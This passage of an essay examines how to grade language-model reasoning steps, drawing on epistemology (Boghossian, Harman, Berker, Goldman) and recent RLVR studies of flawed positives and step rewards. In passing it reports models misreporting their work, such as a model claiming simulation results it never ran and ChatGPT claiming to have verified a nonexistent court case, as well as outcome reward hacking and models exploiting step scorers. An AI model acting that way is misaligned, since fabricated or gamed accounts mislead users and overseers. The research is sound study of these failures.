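In *Blind Reasoning* (2003), Boghossian answers that some inferences are justified without any such belief. Someone who never inferred "q" from "if p then q" and "p" would not have the concept "if", and so could not even think the premise that was supposed to license the inference. Anyone who has the concept is therefore entitled to reason with it, "blindly" but not irresponsibly. Boghossian restricts this to concepts that are not defective, since otherwise a person could coin a word whose rules allowed any conclusion. In the 2014 paper he accordingly describes taking as following a rule, which need not involve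 a belief about the rule. He suspects that rule-following cannot be analysed any further.

That last admission falls short of a full theory, but it is enough to stop the regress, and it suggests a rule for grading. Under this rule, a grader accepts elementary steps such as 3 + 6 = 9 as they stand but requires a stated reason for any step that a competent reader could doubt, such as the one from "positive" to "ill". Where to draw the line depends on the reader and the subject, but a grader who required a reason for every step would be rewarding the model for padding.

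Whether language models can meet the taking condition is a separate question. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager use a different criterion for models, which contrasts inference with mere association. Someone who once vomited after eating lutefisk, a Norwegian fish dish, may feel sick at the smell for years, even after learning that the real cause was poison. Reasons don't change an association. It weakens only through extinction (repeatedly meeting one thing without the other) or counterconditioning (attaching the opposite value to it). So if only conditioning can directly change how a model moves from one representation to the next, the model is probably associating.

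Gottlieb and colleagues then discuss ways to change a model's behaviour. They treat further pre-training as extinction. For example, a toy model that has only read "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will stop following "sleep" with "furiously" after enough training on Wikipedia. They treat fine-tuning on human ratings as counterconditioning. Increasing the randomness of the output doesn't act on any particular transition.

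Conversation is the hard case, because a user can offer a reason and see the answer change. They reply that a model's weights stay fixed during a chat and that its beliefs, if it has any, would have to be in the weights. So what the user writes can't become a belief, and a model can't act for a reason it doesn't believe. They conclude that language models, if they think, probably only associate. Though they don't say so, this would imply that models never meet the taking condition.

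The claim about weights is the weak point. A doctor can reason well from a chart she has just read and will forget by evening. Perhaps a model holds what is in its prompt in a comparable way, without storing it permanently. They grant that a model's picking up a pattern from examples in its prompt doesn't look much like associative learning.

Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that models approximate reliabilist justification but not internalist justification, because they pass on information for which people had already worked out the reasons.

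If either view is right, a grader who applied the taking condition to the model would have to fail every step, including the good ones. It is more useful to apply the condition to the text and ask whether the step lets a reader see why the conclusion follows.

### What follows and what to infer

A grader can't replace support with logical validity, even though a program can often check validity. Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986) explains that rules of logic concern which statements follow from which, and don't settle what anyone should come to believe.

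In Harman's example, Mary believes that if she looks in the cupboard she will see a box of Cheerios. She looks and sees none. Her beliefs are now inconsistent, and in standard logic every statement follows from an inconsistent set, so she could validly derive that the moon is made of cheese. She should instead give up the belief about the Cheerios. A model is in Mary's position when its calculation gives a negative number of apples. Some earlier step must be wrong, but logic alone doesn't determine which one to drop. Harman also points out that anything a person believes has endless trivial consequences, and that it would be foolish to fill one's mind with them. A trace made up of such consequences would be valid at every step.

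But many good inferences are invalid. A's inference is one of them, because the patient could be ill even if everything on the chart is correct. If validity were the only standard, A and B would both get zero.

Explanatory steps do even worse. Suppose someone reasons that the street is wet, and it would be wet if it had rained, so it rained. Logic textbooks list this as the fallacy of affirming the consequent. But if nothing else is likely to have wetted the street, rain is the best explanation and the conclusion is reasonable. Doctors, mechanics and programmers often reason this way when they look for the cause of a problem.

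An added premise can undermine support of this kind, whereas a valid argument stays valid whatever premises someone adds. The inference to rain fails, for example, once we add that a street-cleaning lorry went past at six. So the grader of an inductive or explanatory step has to consider all the relevant evidence the reasoner had, including evidence the step doesn't cite. Conee and Feldman's condition against selective reading requires this too.

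### Marking without the answer

These views suggest how an internalist would grade a step, though none of these philosophers was writing about graders. The grader reads the question and the trace up to the step she is grading, without seeing the answer key or anything after the step. She decides what this material supports and how strongly, then compares that with what the step concludes. Unless the move is elementary, she also checks that the step says what its conclusion rests on.

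"This material" could mean the previous step or the chart, and the difference matters when A misreads the base rate, because the previous step then supports the 67% but the chart doesn't. An evidentialist would call the 67% unjustified, since A still has the chart. A grader who wants to credit the calculation alone can judge it against the previous step, but she should say so on the mark sheet.

The reason for withholding the answer comes from psychology. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported five experiments in which students judged other people's decisions. In one case, a physician performs a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and increase his life expectancy by years, although 8% of patients die from the operation. In some versions the operation succeeds, and in others the patient dies. The students understood that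 they had all the decision maker's relevant information, but they still rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good. With gambles for money, they also rated the thinking as better when the rejected option turned out badly.

Most of the students who were asked whether outcomes should count said no, but they let outcomes count anyway. This suggests that telling graders to ignore the result isn't enough. Baron and Hershey think part of the effect comes from attention, because a death brings to mind the arguments against operating. Likewise, a grader who knows B's patient was ill will easily think of the test's 90% sensitivity.

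Hiding the answer achieves little on an easy problem, because the grader will work it out herself. On a hard problem, she will miss some mistakes without the answer key, because a wrong final answer is useful evidence that the trace contains one. A sensible compromise is to have her record the marks for support before she opens the answer key, and keep any later corrections separate.

### When support can be calculated

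Graders usually have to estimate support without calculating it. When they are given the possible answers, the starting probability of each, and how likely each observation is under each answer, they can calculate support exactly with Bayes' rule. Two papers from late 2026 compare models against that calculation.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) introduces ProteinWorld, an environment in which a model identifies a protein from a series of measurements. The proteins are invented, so the model can't have read about them. The prompt supplies all the probabilities, so any failure comes from the model's reasoning rather than from missing knowledge.

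In one small example there are four equally likely proteins, and a measurement comes back as −1.4657. That value would be very unusual for two of them. Its probability density is about 0.354 under a third, Xylocorein, and about 0.012 under the fourth, Nebulase. The evidence therefore supports Xylocorein to degree

$$\frac{0.354}{0.354+0.012}\approx 0.967$$

When the model Gemma-4-31B had to answer at once, it gave Xylocorein a probability of 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357. It favoured the right one, but with too little confidence. When it could write out its reasoning first, it calculated the densities one after another and got 0.967 and 0.033.

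To measure the distance between what the evidence supports and what a model states, Filbry and his co-authors use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the evidence gives the possible answers probabilities $b_i$ and the model states $q_i$, it is

$$D(b\,\|\,q)=\sum_i b_i\ln\frac{b_i}{q_i}$$

The score is zero for a perfect match and becomes very large if the model nearly rules out an answer that the evidence leaves open. Gemma's immediate answer scores 0.32 and its reasoned one scores 0. In the clinic, A's 15.4% scores 0 and B's 90% scores about 1.5. Unlike the Brier score for a single patient, these scores are the same whether the patient is ill or healthy.

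The full test used five worlds with eight proteins each, and a second task in which models played Twenty Questions about animals. Without written reasoning, every model soon drifted far from the correct probabilities. By the end, each model gave the true answer an average probability more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal reasoner that chose its own experiments. With written reasoning, recent models were nearly exact on the simpler version of ProteinWorld. Their remaining errors came from arithmetic slips or from running out of space before finishing.

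Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models' probabilities were consistent with one another, which any internalist would require. A person who gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative should be willing to pay 1.10 for two bets that together return 1. When models answered related questions in separate chats, more than half of the sets of answers were inconsistent in this way for almost every model and rule. When the questions came in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma. A grader can therefore reasonably expect consistency within a single trace.

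Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, turn the same calculation into a reward for training. In one of their tasks, an agent looks for a red cylinder under four cups. It has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding the cylinder, so cups 2 and 4 are equally likely. At each turn the agent writes down which cups are still possible and then either lifts another cup or gives its answer. They contrast two ways of marking that turn:

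| What the agent writes and does | Share of true claims, for a judge who sees the answer | Reward from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Cups 2, 4", lifts cup 2 | 1/2 | −0.07 |
| "All", lifts cup 2 | 1/4 | −2.64 |
| "Cups 2, 4", answers cup 4 | 1/2 | −7.49 |
| "Cup 4", answers cup 4 | 1 or 0 | −17.34 |

The judge in the middle column gives the careful agent half marks, and gives the guesser full marks if the cylinder happens to be under cup 4. These scores are illustrative, not taken from a real judge. The reward on the right doesn't depend on where the cylinder is. One part compares the agent's action with what an ideal teacher would do with the same evidence. This part is 0 for either lift and −7.42 for either answer, because an ideal teacher wouldn't guess when one more lift could locate the cylinder. The other part compares the written note with the evidence, so "all" lowers the reward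 more than "cups 2, 4", and "cup 4" lowers it most.

Sin and his co-authors trained three models on the part of this reward that scores the action, and tested them on three sets of tasks. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations, by an average of 17.1 percentage points. Two methods that rewarded only the final answer lowered accuracy by 1.0 and 5.1 points. A method that added a language model as judge, with access to the hidden answer, raised it by 7.9 points. The methods also differed in how they sampled the agents' turns, so the reward may not explain all of the difference from the judge method.

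The gain came from waiting for sufficient evidence before answering. On the three sets of tasks, the trained agents answered with sufficient evidence in 51%, 12% and 74% of episodes, compared with 8%, 0.4% and 36% for the original models. When the evidence was equally good, the trained agents' answers were no more accurate than the original models'. In Conee and Feldman's terms, the original models had often suspended judgment in writing, noting that several answers were still possible, but then picked one anyway. Depending on the model and task, they answered on 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and they had written that it was. After training, the range was 0.1% to 2.2%.

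An internalist should also worry that rewarding a model for well-supported statements doesn't automatically teach it to act on them. When Sin and colleagues rewarded one model for writing down what the evidence supported, but not for its actions, its accuracy on the training tasks barely changed (24.6%, against 24.5% for the untrained model with the same note). In a set of simulated kitchen tasks, its accuracy fell from 34.0% to 19.7%.

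A grader can mark a step exactly only if someone has written down the probabilities, as in ProteinWorld's prompts and the clinic's chart. Two careful graders of an election forecast may start from different base rates and disagree about the same step. Even in a simulation, the evidence-based reward meets the internalist standard only if the agent knows the simulator's rules. Otherwise the agent loses marks for ignoring support it had no way to see.

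### Reasons that only look good

When the grader has to judge by eye, a step can look well supported without being so. In the harder version of ProteinWorld, for example, no exact formula exists, and the sensible method is to simulate many random cases on a computer. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked this out, described the simulation it would run, and reported results, although it had no way to run anything. It gave one protein 85% when the correct figure was 26%. A grader who looked only for a good stated ground would have passed the step, because the stated method was right. When the model could run code, it gave the same protein 26.6%.

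The philosopher Hilary Kornblith has long argued that people do something similar. According to Nagel, Kornblith thinks a person who reflects on why she believes something mostly makes up reasons she never had, and ends up more confident but hardly more reliable. Nagel finds the same pattern in chatbots. In 2023 a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had supplied was real. The case did not exist, but ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked and found the case in legal databases.

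Nagel doesn't think this makes stated reasons worthless. She gave GPT-4 a problem about ordering pizzas for a tournament. The model worked through it in steps, got the right answer, 39, and afterwards explained its working accurately. When she made it answer in one short sentence, it said 61, and when she asked how it had arrived at 61, it gave a confused explanation that went through 41 and ended at 64. This is a single problem and an old model, but it supports asking for the reasons before the conclusion. Reasons that a model gives afterwards may only be a defense of what it has already written, and even reasons that come first may not be the ones that led to its answer.

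Her main reply to Kornblith is that reflection helps other people more than the person reflecting, because once the steps are written out, someone else can find the mistake. She cites research finding that people build lazy arguments for their own side but assess other people's quite strictly, especially when they don't already accept the conclusion. On one well-known logic puzzle, small groups do much better than individuals, even when the members start out arguing for two different wrong answers. If this carries over to grading, the grader should not be the model that wrote the trace. There is also a second reason to hide the answer from the grader, since one who already knows that the conclusion is true will assess the steps less strictly.

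But a separate grader can't find everything by reading the trace. Nagel observes that the wording of a legal citation doesn't show whether the case is real, and the same is true of a simulation's output. When a step depends on something outside the trace, the grader has to look it up.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, automate this kind of checking for chess. They first teach a model to write its analysis in a fixed template, with a win rate for each candidate move, and a program then compares the claims with a chess engine. They call training on these checks together with the final move *verifiable process supervision*. One of their measures tests whether the conclusion fits the stated reasons, without using the engine, by counting how often the model chooses the move to which it gave the highest win rate.

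Training a Llama-based model on the final move alone raised its accuracy from 21.5% to 54.1% but cut this consistency from 97.8% to 31.2%, so in more than two thirds of positions it recommended a move that its own analysis did not favour. Training with verifiable process supervision gave 54.5% accuracy and 98.5% consistency. A small model showed the same pattern, less strongly, on grade-school arithmetic. Training on answers alone raised its accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0% but lowered the agreement between reasoning and answer from 82.1% to 62.1%, while verifiable process supervision gave 76.3% accuracy and 88.9% agreement.

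These figures also show that consistency alone proves little. Before any reinforcement learning, the chess model's conclusions matched its stated reasons 97.8% of the time, but it found the best move in about one position in five. Its conclusions followed from its win rates, which were inaccurate. An internalist would reply, correctly, that the model had no good reason to believe those win rates, but the grader needed an engine to find out how inaccurate they were.

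Kim and colleagues also had three language models mark the chess commentary from 1 to 5. They matched the systems for accuracy so that better moves could not explain better marks. Commentary from verifiable process supervision averaged 3.42 and 3.27 for the two models tested, compared with 2.58 and 2.27 for models trained only on final moves, which never learned the template. The gap was 1.3 and 1.4 points for clarity and 0.9 and 1.5 for completeness. It was smaller for fluency (0.7 and 0.6) and for relevance (0.4 and 0.6), which measures whether the commentary analyses the right moves for reasons specific to the position. A template that fixes what to cover and in what order will tend to make commentary clearer and more complete, so some of the difference may reflect the layout. A developer who wants a judge to reward well-supported reasoning could test whether layout affects its marks by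 giving it the same argument in two layouts, and a bad argument in the better one.

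## Judging a step by whether it leads to the right answer

Developers who train reasoning models often grade a step by its value, which they can estimate with only an answer key and enough computing power. Nobody has to keep records of how often a kind of inference works or decide whether the premises support the conclusion.

For a question $q$, a model $\pi$ and the steps $s_1,\dots,s_t$ written so far, the value is

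$$V_\pi(q,s_{1:t})=P(\text{final answer correct}\mid q,\ s_{1:t},\ \pi\text{ writes the rest})$$

and the latest step's own contribution is the change it makes:

$$\Delta_t=V_\pi(q,s_{1:t})-V_\pi(q,s_{1:t-1})$$

If a model solves a problem in 40% of attempts from scratch and in 70% of attempts that begin with a certain first step, that step has a value of 0.7 and contributes 0.3.

Lee and Hockenmaier describe two other ways to measure how useful a step is. A grader with a reference solution can check whether the step appears in it. Researchers can also train one model, $g'$, to predict the answer from the question alone and another, $g$, to predict it from the question and the step. They then compare the probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer $a$:

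$$\log g(a\mid q,s)-\log g'(a\mid q)$$

If $g'$ gives the correct answer 40% and $g$ gives it 98%, the step scores ln(0.98/0.40), or about 0.90.

Value, unlike conditional reliability, is about the final answer rather than the step's own conclusion, so a false step can have a high value. Suppose a model is asked whether 91 is prime. 91 is 7 × 13, but it looks prime, so the model might correctly answer "not prime" in only 40% of attempts. Once it writes "91 is divisible by 3", which is false, it will almost certainly go on to answer "not prime".

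A true step can also be useless. In the Game of 24, which Lee and Hockenmaier use as an example, a player has to make 24 from four numbers with basic arithmetic. With 4, 5, 6 and 7, one solution starts with 5 + 7 = 12, then subtracts 6 and multiplies by 4. A player who starts with 4 + 5 = 9 has added correctly, but no combination of 6, 7 and 9 makes 24. The step has a value of zero unless the player starts over.

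Many models go back and correct their mistakes, which makes a step's value harder to interpret. If a model nearly always solves a certain question, every step it writes there has a value near 1, including the mistakes it later corrects. A weaker model could write the same sound first step and get a low value for it because it usually gets the rest wrong. The value depends on both the step and the model that continues from it, so it changes when the developer trains that model further.

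There is also a limit on what value can do about flawed positives. The contributions of all the steps in a trace add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t=V_\pi(q,s_{1:T})-V_\pi(q)$$

After the last step, the trace has given its answer, so the first term on the right is 1 or 0. On a question that the model solves 40% of the time, the step credits therefore add up to 0.6 in every trace with the right answer and −0.4 in every trace with a wrong answer. Grading by value changes which steps get the credit, but a flawed positive still gets as much total credit as a flawless solution to the same question.

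### Trading one belief for others

Philosophers have argued about a similar standard for beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* compares it with utilitarianism in ethics. A utilitarian says what is good in itself, such as pleasure, then ranks actions by how much of it they produce, and calls an action right if no alternative ranks higher. An epistemic consequentialist does the same for beliefs, usually taking true belief as the good, a view Goldman calls *veritism*.

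Veritists normally add that false belief is bad, for a reason that goes back to William James. Someone who wanted only truths could get them all by believing every statement and its negation, and someone who wanted only to avoid error could do so by believing nothing.

Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, argues that the whole approach is mistaken. His main example is Fumerton's version of a case from Roderick Firth. A scientist has thought hard about whether God exists and concluded that he doesn't. She needs a grant from a religious organization that funds only believers, and she is too poor a liar to fool its review board. If she came to believe in God, she would get the grant, and her research would give her many new true beliefs and correct many false ones.

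Hardly anyone would say she'd be justified in believing in God for this reason. To a veritist, though, so many true beliefs would seem to outweigh one false one. Berker compares this to a doctor who kills a healthy patient to give his organs to five others. Critics of utilitarianism say it ignores the separateness of persons, and Berker says epistemic consequentialists ignore the separateness of propositions. He thinks their mistake is worse. Most people accept some trade-offs between one person's good and another's, but he thinks the truths a belief brings about elsewhere can never help to justify it.

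Berker's criticism extends beyond reliabilism. He counts BonJour among the consequentialists because BonJour treats justification as a means to truth, even though BonJour found Norman's clairvoyant belief irrational. Fumerton is one of the few exceptions.

One way to avoid this problem is to count only the beliefs a person holds at the same moment, which excludes the scientist's later discoveries. Berker finds this restriction arbitrary and gives a case it doesn't handle. Someone believes three equally plausible claims and learns that exactly one of them is false. He spends a few minutes trying to find out which, gives up, and goes back to believing all three. He ought to suspend judgment, but believing all three gives him two true beliefs and only one false one at the same moment.

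A veritist could say that one falsehood outweighs two truths. Berker then adds more claims. If a truth has value 1 and a falsehood has value $-d$, believing $n$ claims of which one is false yields $n-1-d$, while suspending judgment yields 0. Even if $d$ is 10, believing twelve claims, one of them false, is better than suspending judgment.

Reliabilists answer the case of the scientist differently. Under Goldman's clauses, the reliability of a process depends on the beliefs it produces, not on later discoveries that a grant pays for. People who believe whatever a funder wants them to believe will often be wrong, so the scientist's belief is unjustified. In *Reliabilism, Veritism, and Epistemic Consequentialism* (2015), Goldman replied that Berker had misconstrued process reliabilism and found no new or substantial defect in it. *A defence of Epistemic Consequentialism* (2014) also concludes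 that reliabilism survives the objection.

In *Reply to Goldman*, Berker (2015) says he never intended two of the cases Goldman discusses to be counterexamples to process reliabilism. He thinks Goldman's responses to the type of case he did intend as a counterexample all fail, some because they restrict processes implausibly.

A trade-off can arise within a single process. Suppose that whenever a man considers a whole number, he believes it isn't prime. There are 78,498 primes below a million, so over that range he is right about 92% of the time. If 92% is reliable enough, his success with other numbers seems to justify his absurd belief that 7 isn't prime. A reliabilist could reply that he had a better process available, because he could have tried dividing 7 by smaller numbers, and Goldman's theory has a condition for such cases. But that reply doesn't work for someone who can't divide.

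The comparison with ethics supports Berker's argument less than the examples do. The philosopher Christian Piller points out that each person deserves respect and can complain about how others treat them, but that it isn't reasonable to think the same of each proposition. Piller offers this as a warning about the analogy, not as a refutation. The scientist's belief still seems unjustified even if propositions have no rights.

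None of these philosophers discusses step labels, but the objection applies more directly to value than to reliabilism. Value credits a step only for what follows it, so a grader who used it would have to approve of the scientist's new belief. He can't give the reliabilist's reply, that only the step's own conclusion counts, without giving up value as the standard.

A developer could reply that she isn't grading beliefs, since much of a trace consists of moves like "try some small cases first", which are neither true nor false. Berker himself sees the appeal of judging actions by their consequences, and it is natural to choose the next move by how likely it is to lead to the right answer. But a grader that also marks assertions this way can give a high mark to a false one, such as "91 is divisible by 3", if the right answer is likely to follow.

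### What a sound step adds to a right answer

If the final answer is right, it isn't obvious why anyone should care how the model got there. Plato raised a similar question in the *Meno*, about why knowledge is worth more than true belief. In Linda Zagzebski's version, as retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who already has the good cup of espresso she wanted doesn't care whether it came from a reliable machine, because that wouldn't make it taste any better. Likewise, if reliability matters only because it tends to produce true beliefs, it seems to add nothing to a belief that is already true.

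Philosophers call this the *swamping problem*, because the value of being true seems to swamp the value of having been likely to be true. Jonathan Kvanvig, among others, has pressed it. It affects any theory on which justification matters as a means to truth, and Zagzebski applies it to BonJour's internalism as well. Pritchard, in *Veritism and epistemic value*, agrees that it isn't a special problem for reliabilism, and thinks Goldman could answer it simply.

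In *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge* (2009), Goldman and Erik Olsson answer that someone who got a true belief from a reliable process is more likely to have true beliefs in the future than someone who got the same belief by luck. A good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine, but the machine's owner can expect another good cup tomorrow. Goldman and Olsson add that people come to value reliable processes for their own sake, even if they first valued them only for their results.

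The argument about the future assumes that similar questions will come up again, that the person will still have the process and use it, and that it will stay reliable in the new cases. Someone who will never face a similar question again has no reason, on this argument, to care whether the process is reliable.

Training a model fits these assumptions well, though the comparison is an inference, since Goldman and Olsson were writing about people. The developer already has the answers to the training questions. She rewards a solution so that the model will write more like it, and she wants the model to *generalize*, which means doing well on questions it wasn't trained on. Suppose sound reasoning always gives the right answer and faulty reasoning gives it 25% of the time. Even if both methods give the right answer to a training question, a model that reasons the same way on the next question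 is certain to get it right with the sound method and has only a 25% chance with the faulty one.

By the same argument, a developer should encourage A's reasoning for the sake of later patients, even though A got this one wrong.

Goldman and Olsson count future true beliefs as part of what makes a well-formed belief worth having. Berker says future true beliefs can't justify a present one. The two positions are compatible, because whether a belief is worth having is a separate question from whether it is justified. Likewise, a developer can want sound steps because they help produce correct answers later, and still judge each step by whether its premises support it.

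The assumption most likely to fail is that the process stays reliable in new cases. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) studies models that answer causal questions correctly for the wrong reasons. Chang and Geng call it *Reward Entrenchment* when training keeps rewarding those answers and the model becomes more committed to a wrong picture of what causes what.

Someone who thinks a barometer's needle causes storms can still forecast them correctly, because falling pressure both moves the needle and brings storms. He will be wrong the first time somebody moves the needle by hand. Chang and Geng prove that when a hidden cause produces two things, a reward that depends only on those two things can't rule out the idea that one causes the other. To find out whether it does, the learner has to see what happens when someone intervenes.

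Chang and Geng also tested whether it helps to tell a model what is wrong with its reasoning. On questions where GPT-4 Turbo had mistaken a correlation for a cause, it reached the right answer 31.4% of the time after feedback on the outcome alone and 90.5% of the time after criticism of its causal reasoning. For GPT-5.2 the figures were 24.5% and 77.6%. But four other models recovered in about 90% of cases or more from outcome feedback alone, which left little room for criticism to help. One of them, Claude Sonnet 3.5, did worse with criticism, though on only 12 questions. Chang and Geng haven't yet trained a language model on this kind of feedback, and their evidence about learning over time comes from a simulation.

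### How often a right answer rests on faulty reasoning

Some simple arithmetic shows when flawed positives should be common. Let $v$ be the share of solutions that reason validly, and assume that these always reach the right answer. Let $g$ be the chance that a faulty solution reaches it anyway. A reward for correct answers then goes to $v+(1-v)g$ of all solutions, and the faulty share of the rewarded ones is

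$$F=\frac{(1-v)\,g}{v+(1-v)\,g}$$

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, divide up the reward in much the same way. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training on answers that a program can check.) They note that blind guessing succeeds 50%, 25% or 10% of the time when a question has two, four or ten options. With those rates, and 1% for a question with no options to choose from, $F$ comes out as follows:

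| Solutions that reason validly | g = 50% | g = 25% | g = 10% | g = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 69% | 47% | 8% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 5% | 3% | 1% | 0.1% |

When half of the solutions are valid, one in five rewards on a four-option test goes to faulty reasoning, compared with one in a hundred on a test with open answers. This share is highest on the hardest questions, because few solutions to them are valid.

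A model can also get more reward by becoming luckier. If $v$ is 50% and $g$ rises from 25% to 50%, the share of rewarded solutions rises from 62.5% to 75%. Raising the share of valid solutions from 50% to 67%, with $g$ still at 25%, would have the same effect, and the reward doesn't show which happened. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes this point with a similar formula and calls the result *outcome reward hacking*.

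In one of their examples, four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. One is counterfeit and has a different weight, and the model has to find the smallest number of weighings that will identify it. The model starts by weighing the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins. The two sides would not balance even if all four coins were genuine, so the model's deductions from how the scale tips have no support. It still concludes correctly that two weighings are enough, so it would get the full reward.

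In practice $g$ depends on more than the number of options, because models can often eliminate implausible options without knowing the answer. Guo and colleagues cut questions from a standard test down to the right option and a single wrong one, trained models on them, and then tested the models on questions with ten options. Training with the wrong option that was least tempting to the model led to scores of 49.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and 39.9% for Qwen2-7B. Training with the most tempting one led to 53.2% and 47.0%. Blind guessing would succeed half the time in both versions of the training questions, so the difference must come from how easily a model could reject the wrong option for poor reasons.

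Several groups have measured how often correct answers in mathematics come with faulty reasoning. The 51.8% that Lee and Hockenmaier cite comes from ProcessBench, published in 2024, and concerns correct answers to olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH set. The models that wrote those solutions are now old. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had three models solve competition-style problems, and a fourth, Qwen3-32B, found unreliable reasoning in 20% to 40% of the solutions with correct answers. Ye and colleagues used Claude to judge 2,000 samples from one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and put the faulty share at 26.28%.

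Those rates are far too high for blind guessing. If faulty reasoning reached the right answer only 1% of the time, then for 30% of correct answers to come from faulty reasoning, just 2% of all solutions would have to be valid. If a model answers half of its questions correctly and 30% of those correct answers come from faulty reasoning, its faulty solutions reach the right answer about 23% of the time. Some of those that do presumably contain a slip that doesn't affect the result. In others, the model may have recognized the problem and given the right answer without deriving it, which some researchers call a miracle step.

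The judges are another source of doubt. Ding and colleagues found that many models are too critical when they look for flawed positives, and object to things like an unsimplified fraction. If a judge wrongly flags a fifth of the sound solutions, the measured share of flawed positives can never fall below 20%, however well the model reasons. Two different judges gave broadly similar figures, which is some reassurance, although they judged different problems.

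### What happens when training rewards them

Ding and colleagues also found that flawed positives were most common among problems a model rarely solved, as expected from the table above. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for correct answers only. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers that came from flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%.

It is surprising that the share of correct answers reached through faulty reasoning didn't fall, because it should fall as valid solutions become more common. If accuracy doubled from a hypothetical 30% to 60% while the faulty share stayed at 30%, a faulty solution's chance of reaching the right answer would have risen from about 11% to 31%. Either training made the model better at reaching right answers through faulty reasoning, or the judge was flagging a fixed proportion of sound solutions. The published figures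 don't show which happened.

In a further trial, Ding and colleagues treated flawed positives as wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at the start but ended with clearly better scores on AIME24, a set of competition problems. They conclude that flawed positives help early on, when the model can't yet produce fully correct solutions, and hold it back later by reinforcing flawed reasoning.

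The FAPO training method gives a sound correct solution a reward of 1, a flawed positive (a right answer reached by faulty reasoning) 0 and a wrong answer −1. The model writes several solutions to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose that early in training, eight attempts at a question include one sound solution, two flawed positives and five wrong answers. The average reward is −0.5, so training encourages the flawed positives. Later there may be five sound solutions, two flawed positives and one wrong answer. The average is then +0.5, so training discourages the flawed positives. The switch happens when sound solutions start to outnumber wrong ones, so nobody has to set its timing in advance.

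The method needs a fast way to detect flawed positives, so Ding and colleagues trained a small model to do it. Lucky guesses are a problem here too, because a detector that only answers yes or no will often be right by chance. When the detector correctly reports a flaw, its reward depends on how close the step it points to is to the actual faulty step. With this detector in use, the share of flawed positives fell during training, and scores rose on two sets of competition problems and one set of graduate-level science questions.

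Ye and colleagues use step scores to choose which solutions to train on. They argue that a model rewarded directly for high step scores learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes, especially on unusual solutions absent from the scorer's training data. They therefore generate more solutions than they need and discard those with correct answers but low-scoring steps. In one version they also discard wrong answers whose steps score well, so training wouldn't penalize a reasoner like A for bad luck.

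The filter does modestly better than chance. Removing the lower-scoring half of the solutions with correct answers removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, compared with about 50% if half had been removed at random. By these figures, the flawed share of the remaining solutions falls from 26% to about 18%. Models trained this way still improved almost 2% more than the comparison group with the same amount of compute.

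A small study by Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, complicates the idea that rewarding steps leads to better reasoning. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on grade-school arithmetic with five different rewards. They measured accuracy on 1,319 test questions and, for 45 of them, checked whether the reasoning was well formed and free of contradictions and unsupported jumps.

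| Reward | Correct answers | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 33.1% | 56% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | not reported |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |

The model rewarded only for its steps was the most accurate but had the fewest valid traces. Palandye and colleagues write in their abstract that its steps were more valid than those of the answer-only model, but their figures show the opposite. With 45 questions, the gap between 22% and 40% could be due to chance, but the gap between 22% and 60% probably isn't. The untrained model's accuracy was measured without written reasoning, so some of the improvement in every row may come from writing out steps.

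The reward for steps may explain the odd result. A step earned credit if its calculation matched one in the reference solution, which is the first of the two measures of usefulness that Lee and Hockenmaier describe. The program didn't check whether a step followed from the one before. A model could earn the reward by producing the expected numbers with poor reasoning between them, while a sound solution by another route would earn little. The model trained this way also wrote far too much. The length of its solutions differed from the reference by about six and a half steps on average, compared with about three and a half for the answer-only model. Adding even a 10% weight on the final answer was associated with much tidier traces and a drop in accuracy of less than three percentage points.

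## Discovering a conclusion and justifying it

Much of what a model writes before it answers is search. It tries and drops several ideas, and only near the end sets out steps meant to support its conclusion. A grader can mark the search, the finished argument or both. Philosophers of science distinguish discovering a conclusion from justifying it, which bears on this choice. They drew the distinction for scientists, though, and applying it to model traces here is mostly an inference.

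Hans Reichenbach gave the distinction its usual names in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). The *context of discovery* is how a thinker finds a conclusion, and the *context of justification* is how she defends it. He compared the way someone finds a theorem with the way they present it in public. He thought psychologists could study the finding, but epistemologists should study a *rational reconstruction* of it. A reconstruction starts and ends where the scientist's thinking did, but replaces the steps in between with ones she could defend. Reichenbach added that even published papers only approximate a rational reconstruction, because their authors leave gaps.

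Karl Popper had already drawn a similar distinction in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934. He held that how someone thinks of a theory is not a matter for logic, any more than how a composer thinks of a tune. Logic applies once scientists start testing the theory. Popper went further than Reichenbach by denying that passing tests makes a theory true or even probable.

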